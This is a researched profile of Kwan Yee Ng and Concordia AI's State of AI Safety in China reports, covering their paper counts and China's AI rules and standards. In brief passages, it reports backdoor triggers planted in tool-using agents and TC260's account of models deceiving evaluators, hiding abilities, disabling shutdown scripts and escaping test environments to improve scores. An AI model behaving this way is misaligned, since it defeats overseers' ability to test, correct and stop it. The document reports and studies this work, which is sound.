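# Kwan Yee Ng on AI Safety in China

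## Who Kwan Yee Ng is and the question she set out to answer

Kwan Yee Ng works on international AI governance, the effort by states, companies and scientists to agree on how to handle the risks of artificial intelligence across borders. She works at Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. She co-wrote its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, which describe Chinese research, regulation and expert opinion in English. She also takes part in talks between Chinese and Western specialists and helps write international scientific reports on AI risk.

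### Career

Ng came to AI through international relations, which she studied as an undergraduate at the London School of Economics. She took a master's degree at Peking University as a Yenching Scholar, a programme that brings graduates from many countries to study China. *Kwan Yee Ng*, her research affiliate profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the fullest account of what she did next. She was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future and closed in 2024. She then worked with Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese scholar of relations with the United States, at Peking University's Institute for International and Strategic Studies before joining Concordia AI. Neither this profile nor the similar one at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, gives the year she joined.

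Most profiles call her a senior program manager. She had that title when she appeared on a Carnegie Council podcast in May 2024 and still had it on 26 April 2025, the date of the Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwan Yee NG* (2025). Her newest recorded title, Head of International AI Governance, comes from the announcement of Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, an event where she moderated a panel. The announcement has no year, but the event presented a report that came out in July 2025, so her title changed between April 2025 and some point after that July. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, lists her under Concordia AI without a title.

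Her job is mainly diplomatic. According to her Oxford profile, she manages Concordia AI's engagement with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and unofficial dialogues between countries, and also does research on AI safety in China. She is also a named co-author of technical and scientific work. A bibliographic database entry, *Kwan Yee Ng*, lists four papers between 2023 and 2025, including *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*. These are collective works, and the entry doesn't show who wrote what.

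### Concordia AI

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI. Before working in AI he was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025). His organisation tries to bridge the divide between China and the West, and he has held advisory posts on both sides. He advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI gathering, and is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an American non-profit research organisation with a British subsidiary. GovAI's *Brian Tse* still uses the firm's former name, Concordia Consulting. Concordia AI now has a second office in Singapore.

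Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which Ng wrote with Jason Zhou and Tse, divides the organisation's work into advising on AI safety and governance in China, building a technical safety field there, and cooperating internationally. The advisory work includes a post as deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. To build the field, Concordia AI organised what it describes as China's first fellowship on AI safety and alignment, and co-hosted a full-day forum at the Beijing Academy of AI's 2023 conference. Its international work included attending the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. In December 2024, it and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought more than 20 specialists from over six countries to a closed workshop on safety testing.

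The organisation has since done more of its own technical work. It published a framework for managing frontier AI risk with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated laboratory. Yawen Duan led that project while at Concordia AI, according to MATS's *Yawen Duan*. The organisation also runs a monitoring platform, which at launch tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. A new version followed in July 2026. Ng's part in these projects, if any, is undocumented. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad wrote the signed posts from May to October 2026 in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, so the judgements in those posts are not evidence of Ng's views.

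Concordia AI has an obvious conflict of interest because it advises Chinese institutions and also reports on them to foreigners. On a page of the 2024 report that addresses this, it says it is independent and has no affiliation with, or funding from, any government or political group. It acknowledges consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but says none of this business related to producing the report. The page doesn't give the sums or name the organisation's other sources of income. It also doesn't name the clients, so readers cannot check whether the report assesses any of them.

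The advisory posts matter at least as much as the fees. Four central government departments oversee the Industry Alliance. The 2024 report rates the alliance's safety committee, on which Concordia AI holds its post, as the alliance's most active body on frontier safety. The rating may well be right, and the report does disclose the post, though some thirty slides later. The report also criticises Chinese developers. It says that three laboratories that had recently published details of their safety measures "appear to have taken little action on frontier AI safety". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the consultancy is simply flattering its clients. Access to Chinese institutions makes the reports informative, but it is also a reason to check their favourable judgements against outside sources.

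### The question

Ng put the question behind this work most plainly on 9 May 2024 in *The State of AI Safety in China*, a Carnegie Council podcast episode with Tse. The host, Wendell Wallach, asked her what would most surprise Western listeners about AI safety in China. She began with the debate that followed the launch of ChatGPT. She said some influential voices, whom she did not name, had described AI development as a zero-sum competition between China and certain Western countries, and had argued that "China does not care or is unlikely to act to reduce AI risks". That claim led her to ask how much China actually cares about the risks of frontier AI and whether it will take meaningful action on them.

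She opened by asking the question without answering it. On the episode's page, Carnegie Council states much more confidently, in its own words, that AI safety in China is far more advanced than people generally appreciate. Five days later, Concordia AI published the spring 2024 edition of its report, which Ng co-authored and which gives her answer at length.

The claim she was questioning matters because it works as an argument against restraint in the West. If China will race ahead whatever others do, a country that slows down to make its systems safer gives up its lead and gets no safety in return. In an article for *Time*, which his organisation reposted as Concordia AI's *Op-Ed*, Tse called this reasoning "flawed logic" that provides an excuse for "a reckless race to the bottom". Tse wrote the article alone. In the podcast, Ng makes the case more calmly and leaves open the possibility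 that the sceptics are partly right.

The two parts of her question also need different evidence. Speeches, signatures and scientific papers help show whether China cares, while binding rules, tests that a model can fail, funding and staff help show whether it will act. A government can do well on one and badly on the other. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (a separate body from Carnegie Council), took up the same problem that summer. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found "mounting evidence" that China shared the concern about extreme risks. But he was wary of reading too much into diplomacy. When China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risk in November 2023, it took on no new obligations and kept its place in international talks, which it would have wanted anyway.

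Sheehan also pointed to a saying common among Chinese policy advisers, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. This is the sceptics' best remaining argument, because Chinese leaders could take the danger from AI seriously and still decide that falling behind the United States is worse.

### Frontier AI, alignment and loss of control

Ng limited her question to frontier AI. The 2024 report charts AI systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it is narrow and low-risk, and GPT-3 because it is general but too weak. The report covers only non-military risks, so it also excludes autonomous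 weapons. The scheme follows the 2023 Bletchley summit, and some of its examples are dated, since GPT-3.5 is no longer at the frontier in 2026.

Under this definition, the fact that China regulates AI heavily does not answer Ng's question. China's first AI-specific regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required providers to evaluate their algorithms. Sheehan explains that the purpose was to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and of material that infringed citizens' economic or social rights. These requirements do not show concern about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

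*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The 2024 report uses a broader description to sort Chinese research papers, which covers controlling AI systems' propensities and making their actions benefit society. Benefit to society is a more political standard than intention, because somebody has to decide what is beneficial. FLAMES, a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark included in the report, tests models for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony.

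*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In 2026 President Xi Jinping called for constant refinement of "measures to forestall loss of control", in a speech that appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, compiled the memo to show China's willingness to cooperate, so it is a selection of encouraging statements.

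For years, senior Chinese leaders called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. In 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry came closer to the safety researchers' concern when it called for AI to always remain under *human* control. Xi repeated that call in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

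### The two senses of anquan

The hardest word is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security, so the Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also covers AI security. In the 2024 report, AI safety means protection against broad harm that AI systems could cause through accidents or misuse. AI security means protecting the systems themselves against attack and compromise, including a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), its data and the buildings that house it. Ng and her co-authors set out to cover only safety, but they keep some topics that belong to both, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks and the ability of models to withstand hostile inputs. Where a Chinese text is ambiguous, they write "AI safety/security".

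In Chinese policy, *anquan* also covers the control of political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions that accompany a Chinese safety standard and were partly written by a key body involved in drafting it. Some test whether a model identifies advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, or Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. A model could pass every such test and still give competent help with a chemical weapon. Anyone who counts Chinese documents about *anquan* as evidence of concern for frontier safety will therefore count too many unless they check what each one covers.

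A clause from July 2024 shows how much translation can matter. At the Third Plenum, the Communist Party's leadership set out its economic and social policy for the coming years. In the official English version, the clause on AI is a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The official wording suggests watching over AI so that it stays safe, while the literal one calls for a regulatory system. The Chinese word for "safety" can also mean "security", so the clause could be about hackers or censorship.

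Sheehan inferred the clause's meaning from the surrounding text. It appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, while the document deals with AI-generated content in a different section. He was confident that the leadership was not referring to content here. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) connected the same phrase with a document from a group under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which raises concerns about "illegal and harmful content" and "ideological security". Sheehan's reading is the stronger guide to what the leaders meant because it rests on the plenum text itself. Still, the regulator's document suggests that the officials who carry out such a clause may have other priorities.

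Ng discussed the clause in a talk that October. In *AI Policy in China* (2024), she used the official translation and, like Sheehan, relied on context. She cited the official study materials, co-edited by Xi, which treat AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. She was now willing to answer the first half of her question, calling this "one of the strongest public signals" that people at the top of the Chinese system were concerned about AI safety. She left the second half open, saying that it remained to be seen how China would put the directive into practice.

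## How the State of AI Safety in China reports are made and what they found

Ng was collecting evidence on this question before any of the reports existed. In February 2022, as a research analyst at Concordia, she gave a talk at a Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) conference and pointed to Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises on China's national AI policy. In 2021 they and their colleagues had written an article on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They summarised possible approaches to alignment, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and acknowledged that AGI safety got relatively little attention in China. Also in 2021, Huang endorsed the Chinese edition of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on alignment, *Human Compatible*, as did Zhang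 Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

Ng said that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model). She thought other topics, such as how to specify a system's goals, had more to do with alignment. Her evidence in 2022 came from a handful of prominent people and their writing, and the State of AI Safety in China reports added a systematic count.

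### The four editions

The first edition came out in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It was about 160 pages long, and its authors knew of no earlier attempt to map AI safety in China comprehensively. The executive summary does not name the authors. The report found that at least 13 notable Chinese laboratories had released preprints on AI safety in the previous year. These laboratories mostly used variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make models pursue the right goals. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Some laboratories had written safety tests for Chinese language models, but the tests did not focus on dangerous capabilities.

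Tse gave copies to other people at the summit. Concordia AI then briefed more than a dozen organisations on the report, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. Politico and Sixth Tone covered it, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, recommended it in his newsletter. This account comes from Concordia AI itself, in the report's next edition, and does not establish whether any of these readers checked the findings.

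The second edition, a deck of 107 slides, came out on 14 May 2024. It credits Jason Zhou, Ng and Tse, in that order, but does not identify a lead author or who wrote which part. They thank Concordia AI's affiliates and collaborators for helping to curate the database of papers, and unnamed expert reviewers for suggesting improvements to the method. Ng said in her October 2024 talk that the report covered policy, technical research, China's international positions, expert and public views, and industry practices.

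Her part in the two later editions is undocumented. Tse presented the 2025 edition on *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host credited the reports to Tse, "the Concordia team and coauthors". Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad signed the announcement, but that does not establish who wrote the report.

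### How the 2024 edition counted research

For the second edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse used a database of papers and preprints from between April 2023 and May 2024. It included only papers that studied frontier models and to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. The frontier model requirement excluded many safety papers on smaller models. Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledge this and explain that they wanted a clearly defined dataset in which they could have high confidence.

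They then sorted the papers by research direction, using categories adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher. Alignment and robustness each had a category. "Systemic safety" covered wider dangers, such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. "Monitoring" covered evaluations for hazardous new abilities, interpretability, and other work, including the detection of trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

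The report identified research groups by collecting the last two or three names on each paper. In computer science, these usually belong to the senior people who guided the work, and the report calls them "anchor" authors. It included a group if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three papers in the database.

ByteDance's Responsible AI team joined the list in 2024. The report describes three of its papers, two on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) and one on watermarking a model's output. Under the rule, those papers alone would qualify the team if one researcher was among the last names on all three, but not if a different researcher filled that position on each, even though the team would have done the same amount of research. The rule therefore favours groups with one dominant senior figure, as many university laboratories have.

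The report uses the word "Chinese" loosely. It leaves ByteDance off its chart of where the groups are, because researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work. Its list also includes Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. Both choices are defensible, but a count of the work that Chinese companies fund should include ByteDance and leave out Microsoft, while a count of the expertise available inside China should do the reverse.

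The 2023 list had 13 groups and the 2024 list had 11, because the standard for inclusion was much higher in 2024. The 2024 report dropped five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023, merged two groups at Tsinghua University because Huang Minlie led the relevant research at both, and added four new ones. It warns against reading the smaller number as a sign of shrinking interest.

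### What the researchers were studying

Zhou, Ng and Tse counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month in the six months before publication, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. These averages imply a database of roughly 130 papers. Alignment was the largest category. Interpretability was much smaller than the other main directions, which looks like a reversal of what Ng had described in 2022. Part of the change comes from the database's filter, which excluded much Chinese interpretability research because the models it used were too small.

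The content of the papers had changed too, and this is better evidence of a shift than the totals. In October 2023 the authors had found that Chinese safety tests did not focus on dangerous capabilities. Seven months later they could point to several that covered them:

- Tianjin University's OpenEval tested models for power-seeking and self-awareness.
- Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench had more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.
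- Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a benchmark on the misuse of AI in chemistry.

Other groups studied failures in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. Researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI planted hidden triggers in agents that shop online or operate software tools, and the attacks often worked. A Tsinghua group devised an attack on systems in which several AI agents work together. Researchers had also done some early work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor. Yang Yaodong of Peking University, for example, had written on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model corrects the output of a stronger one.

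### The later counts

In early 2025, Concordia AI published a review of 2024 that used the same database, extended to mid-December. By its count, the average rose from about 7 papers a month in 2023 to 18 in 2024. Interpretability was still a small category, but it had grown in both number of papers and share of the total. The number of key groups had risen from 11 in May to 24. Universities accounted for most of the increase, while company laboratories went from two to five.

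For the 2025 edition, Concordia AI documented "around 31 groups" that had published a few safety papers, Tse told The Cognitive Revolution. The five leading cities were Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives figures from the 2026 edition. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, compared with around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that about one in ten papers had a co-author from Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI's partner on the frontier risk framework.

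| Edition or update | Papers on frontier AI safety | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | No monthly figure in the summary | At least 13 laboratories, under a looser bar |
| May 2024 | Nearly 15 a month (six-month average) | 11, each with one researcher who anchored three papers |
| Review of 2024 | 18 a month (average for 2024) | 24, same bar |
| 2025 | Around 36 in June 2025, as given in the 2026 edition | Around 31 |
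| July 2026 | 57 in April 2026 | 28 |

The paper counts are easier to compare than the group counts, although the later ones are for single months and the earlier ones are averages. Monthly counts vary, partly because researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines, but April's 57 papers are more than three times the monthly average for 2024. A busy April could hardly explain the whole increase, so output has almost certainly grown if Concordia AI kept the same rules for including papers. In early 2025, Concordia AI had suggested that interest might have levelled off, because the rate held steady through 2024, but the later figures suggest that interest has grown.

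The number of groups is much harder to interpret. Concordia AI thought the rise from 11 to 24 could mean that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus, but the database also covered a longer period, about 20 months by December compared with about 13 in May 2024. A professor who anchored one safety paper every six months would have two papers after 13 months and three after 20, and would reach the threshold without publishing any faster. Unless Concordia AI counted only recent papers, some of the new groups probably qualified this way. The drop from around 31 to 28 is also hard to explain, because Tse's "a few papers" is a loose spoken description and a small change in the threshold or the period could produce the difference.

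### What a paper count can show

The biggest weakness of the counts is that the 2024 edition reports how many safety papers Chinese researchers wrote, but not how many papers they wrote about language models altogether. If a steady 3% of Chinese papers on language models concerned safety, and the total rose from 200 a month to 500, safety papers would rise from 6 a month to 15 without any change in priorities. That is the increase Zhou, Ng and Tse reported. The figures of 200 and 500 are invented, but a boom of this kind is plausible after the launch of ChatGPT.

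The frontier filter makes the problem worse. A researcher who spent years testing whether small image classifiers withstand hostile inputs would have no papers in the database until they ran similar tests on a large language model, even though their concerns had not changed.

Researchers may also choose topics because they are fashionable. According to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a report on AI research in the first quarter of 2026 found that work in mainland China clusters more heavily in hot topics than work elsewhere, while American research covers a wider range. A surge of papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) could therefore mean only that jailbreaks are a good way to get published. A defence that works is useful whatever its author's motives, but the surge would be weaker evidence of how much researchers worry about catastrophe.

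The State of AI Safety in China reports did not rely on the number of papers alone. They also claimed that the research had become more relevant, and the new tests for power-seeking and chemical misuse support that claim. A general boom in language-model papers would not by itself lead anyone to write a test for power-seeking. The share of Chinese language-model papers that are about safety would still be a better measure than the raw count, and Concordia AI could publish both.

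Zhou, Ng and Tse used the anchor authors' past honours as a proxy for research quality. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a top machine-learning conference, or appeared in a Stanford ranking of the top 2% of scientists in each field by citations. Six groups met the award criterion, seven met the ranking criterion, and five met both. They concluded that the groups' safety research was likely to be of high quality.

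That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A whole group passes if it has one decorated professor. The researchers reported their own awards, and the citation data stop at the end of 2022, before most of the papers in the database were written. The honours therefore reflect earlier work, much of it probably on other subjects. There is also no comparison group, and senior professors at Tsinghua and Peking University tend to have distinguished records whatever they study, so 8 out of 11 might be ordinary for leading Chinese AI laboratories. The honours do show that frontier safety had attracted established scientists, which matters in a university system where senior people control students and money.

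*State of AI Safety in China* called its measures "incomplete and lagging", though standard in the field, and told readers to judge the papers for themselves. It also had one piece of direct evidence, since the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had listed a ByteDance paper on unlearning among the best safety papers of 2023. More evidence of that sort, such as whether other researchers use a Chinese benchmark or reproduce a result, would be more informative than old prizes.

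The counts also show little about the companies that build the most capable Chinese models, because most of the groups are at universities. A country could publish 57 safety papers a month while its leading developers used few of them. The counts don't measure money or jobs either, as EconoTimes points out, citing an October 2026 essay in which Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". The rise in papers is real, but it is mostly at universities, which have the least control over what companies release.

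### Expert opinion

The reports also track what prominent scientists say about AI risk. In late 2023 Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, warned in Communist Party newspapers that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhang Hongjiang was one of several well-known figures who wanted companies to reserve a minimum share of staff or funding for safety, with proposals between 10% and 20%. Scientists had gone from raising concerns in scientific venues to raising them where officials would read them, and they now made specific demands. But some of them had already featured in Ng's 2022 talk, and Zhou, Ng and Tse describe the experts who agreed on "red lines" for AI as a small but influential group.

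Concordia AI said that its review of 2024 concentrated on experts who expressed concern about frontier risks, and acknowledged that others disagreed, so the statements it collected cannot show how common that concern is. The review also counts conference forums on safety and governance, which is a fairer measure. At the World AI Conference, 15 of 107 forums (about 14%) dealt with these topics in 2024, up from 10 of 133 (about 8%) the year before. At the Zhongguancun Forum, another large state-backed event, none of the AI forums focused on safety or governance in either year. These counts also cover a much broader category than frontier risk.

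### Public opinion

The reports' evidence is thinnest on public opinion. The 2023 report found that existing surveys were outdated, had few participants and often asked imprecise questions. By May 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse had found only one new relevant poll, by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet. 63% of its respondents agreed that the continued development of AI might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the sample were under 35. The poll left unclear whether "loss of control" meant a rogue superintelligence or something like the unchecked spread of deepfakes, and it did not ask people to weigh the dangers against the benefits.

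The authors drew only tentative conclusions. They wrote that the Chinese public "seem" to expect more benefit than harm from AI, and to think that it could cause human extinction but that the risks are controllable. They put an asterisk on "seem" and told readers to treat the findings with caution, because none of the polls was fully representative. The polls could not support much stronger conclusions, since an unrepresentative poll can show that some respondents hold a view but not how many of China's 1.4 billion people share it.

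The 2023 summary inferred that respondents to one survey believed the risks of AGI were controllable, because they thought it posed existential risks and still wanted it developed. Tse later told The Cognitive Revolution that this belief was the respondents' reason for wanting AGI developed. But people might accept a danger they consider uncontrollable if they expect other countries to build AGI anyway, or if the benefits seem large enough. Tse also mentioned a newer survey of Chinese students, about 80% of whom agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Students are younger and better educated than the population as a whole, so that survey has much the same bias as the poll in The Paper.

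## How she reads China's AI rules, standards and company commitments

Ng's October 2024 talk to AI safety researchers at FAR.AI, an American research organisation, drew on the report she had co-written that spring. She sorted China's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards and local policies. She argued that although China's AI regulations had so far focused on social stability and data security, they had introduced tools that regulators could later use against frontier risks.

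Later events provide a way to check that argument. The evidence comes from other people, including her colleagues at Concordia AI, so it does not show how her own views have changed.

### Three regulations and the tools they created

China's binding AI rules are three regulations, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led most of the work on them. Ng singled out two of the tools the regulations introduced, the *algorithm registry* and the *safety self-assessment*. Providers of certain AI services must file their systems in the government's registry and, as part of registration, assess the safety of their own services.

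Both were in regular use by 2024. Zhou, Ng and Tse counted at least 117 generative AI products and more than 900 deepfake algorithms that companies had registered since August 2023. They also wrote that the government relaxed its generative AI rules in mid-2023 after companies responded to a restrictive first draft, although the final version still imposed costs that companies in most other countries did not face.

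Ng used biological weapons as an example of how China's regulatory tools could serve another purpose. A company that wants to offer a chatbot has to file it with the registry and assess its safety as part of the filing. In 2024 the assessment largely followed a technical document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. If regulators became worried that models could help someone develop a biological weapon, Ng said, they could "plausibly" ask the company to test for that too and include the result in its self-assessment. Regulators might not need a new law or agency to do this, because companies already have to file.

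Her claim is about what regulators could do if they became concerned, so it can be true even though the registry exists largely to control content.

The harder problem is that the existing checks are a poor model for a weapons test. TC260's document told companies to sample at least 4,000 items from their training data and required 96% of them to comply, so a company could pass with 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. That may be a reasonable tolerance for a huge collection of text, but a model fails a weapons test if it gives even one user complete instructions for a pathogen. A useful test would also need biologists to judge whether an answer was dangerous, and someone other than the developer to check the work, since a company assessing itself has a reason to choose easy questions.

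Companies register services, so the check comes when a product is nearly ready for users. That is a sensible time to look for misuse by the public, as in Ng's example, but much too late if a model causes harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The registry is therefore better suited to weapons risks than to loss of control.

### The national AI law

A national law could turn a regulator's request into a legal duty. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and two groups of scholars wrote drafts. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, led one draft, which reached its second version in April 2024. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), led the other. Officials from the legislature, the CAC and two ministries attended a meeting about Zhang's draft, so it had at least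 reached the people who would work on the official law.

Both drafts are mainly about promoting AI, but they also propose special requirements for models above an unspecified size. Zhou, Ng and Tse found other relevant provisions in one or both drafts, including licences for models with certain risky profiles, a new government agency for AI, and a clause on aligning AGI with human values.

Both drafts contain exemptions for open-source AI, which is a serious gap. Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on such models, and that developers cannot repair every copy.

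Ng warned that the law might not come quickly. A senior official from the National People's Congress, China's legislature, had suggested a preference for applying existing regulations flexibly and trying out policies locally. Ng thought this could mean a more incremental approach.

She was right about the following year. Legislative plans changed their wording on AI, and Zhang argued in two newspaper essays that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. According to a summary in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Zhang said the government would add AI provisions to other laws, such as the road traffic safety law. According to a later issue, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law then did much the same, adding a clause on AI but creating no new binding obligations for developers.

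In 2026 officials began to talk about a comprehensive AI law again. In July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, promised to speed up the law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November another NDRC official promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remark and noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

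Scholars have moved faster than the government. In early 2026, CASS outlined changes for a fourth version of its draft that would have developers monitor and assess the risk of catastrophes that could result from loss of control or cascading failures. CUPL scholars also called for a legal framework covering extreme risks. *AI Safety in China* concluded that a national law, if one comes, is now more likely to include such risks. That seems fair, but another promise to hurry, more than three years after the first announcement, is weak evidence that the law is close.

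### The Third Plenum and CnAISDA

Ng thought the Third Plenum's call for systems to oversee AI safety was particularly important, because such meetings set the government's overall direction. She noted that the official study materials also referred favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, the international safety summits and some American safety standards. The leadership was therefore presenting AI safety to its own officials as an area where China could learn from others.

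Many observers expected the plenum to lead to a Chinese AI safety institute that would test models, as the British and American institutes did. In February 2025, prominent experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. They described it as China's counterpart to those institutes.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions whose main function is to represent China abroad. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. Several members test models themselves, but CnAISDA does not. The researchers found its claim to government support credible, but its exact relationship with the government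 unclear. They suspected that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

The three researchers wrote about CnAISDA again in October 2025, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and reported that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An organisation that meant to supervise Chinese developers would presumably want a website in Chinese. The plenum had called for oversight, and CnAISDA gave China a place to discuss that oversight with foreigners.

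### TC260's standards

TC260 has done more than any other body to put severe risks into official documents. In its February 2024 document, which guided self-assessments, it told providers to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication, and misuse in cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Ng added that the document contained no concrete testing requirements for these risks. TC260 later began turning it into a more authoritative national standard, but the first draft, in May 2024, did not specify the long-term risks.

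She was somewhat encouraged that TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published in September 2024, discussed frontier risks extensively. She said it was not yet clear whether the final standards would include those concerns.

TC260 has since updated the framework every year. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that Version 2.0, in September 2025, added principles for grading risks by severity. Version 2.0 also added a principle on preventing loss of control. China Daily quoted a commentary on the CAC's website in which Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called the shift towards keeping AI under human control a "major leap".

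Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 and is much more specific. TC260 lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities, refuse users' instructions or gain access to systems without permission. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and others that broke out of test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 says AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether this will outpace their ability to predict and control it.

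In the same document, many other concerns compete for attention under the heading of *anquan*. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". Its list of safety risks includes illegal content and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips.

One of its principles also repeats almost word for word a passage from a speech Xi Jinping gave two months earlier. In Xinhua's English text of the speech, which MIRI quotes, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. The repetition shows that a leader's words passed quickly down through the layers Ng described. It also makes it harder to tell how much the drafters were expressing their own concern and how much they were following Xi. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* called the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control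 specific to AI, but did not think it was clear that China's leaders were worried about alignment.

Framework 3.0 may matter most to Ng's argument because of who was behind it. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance and with help from one of the CAC's technical centres, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC also led most of the binding rules. Ng had said that the registry could serve new purposes if regulators became concerned about frontier risks, and by September 2026 the main regulator had backed a document that described those risks in detail. Concordia AI headlined a newsletter that month "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks".

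### Is a test for severe risks now mandatory?

There is much less evidence for the next step in her example, in which the regulator requires a test. The frameworks are guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as non-binding, though it thought the document could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said that the CAC had not rushed to follow its generative AI rules with new binding ones, and was instead keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

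In February 2026 CAICT added a "frontier safety" category to its safety benchmark, covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This begins to fill a gap Ng identified in 2024, when official documents named such risks without explaining how to test for them. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the benchmark's risks, and according to *AI Safety in China*, it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest.

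TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's published priorities for 2026 include AI agents, safety guardrails and chatbots that imitate people, but have no separate item on biological weapons or loss of control.

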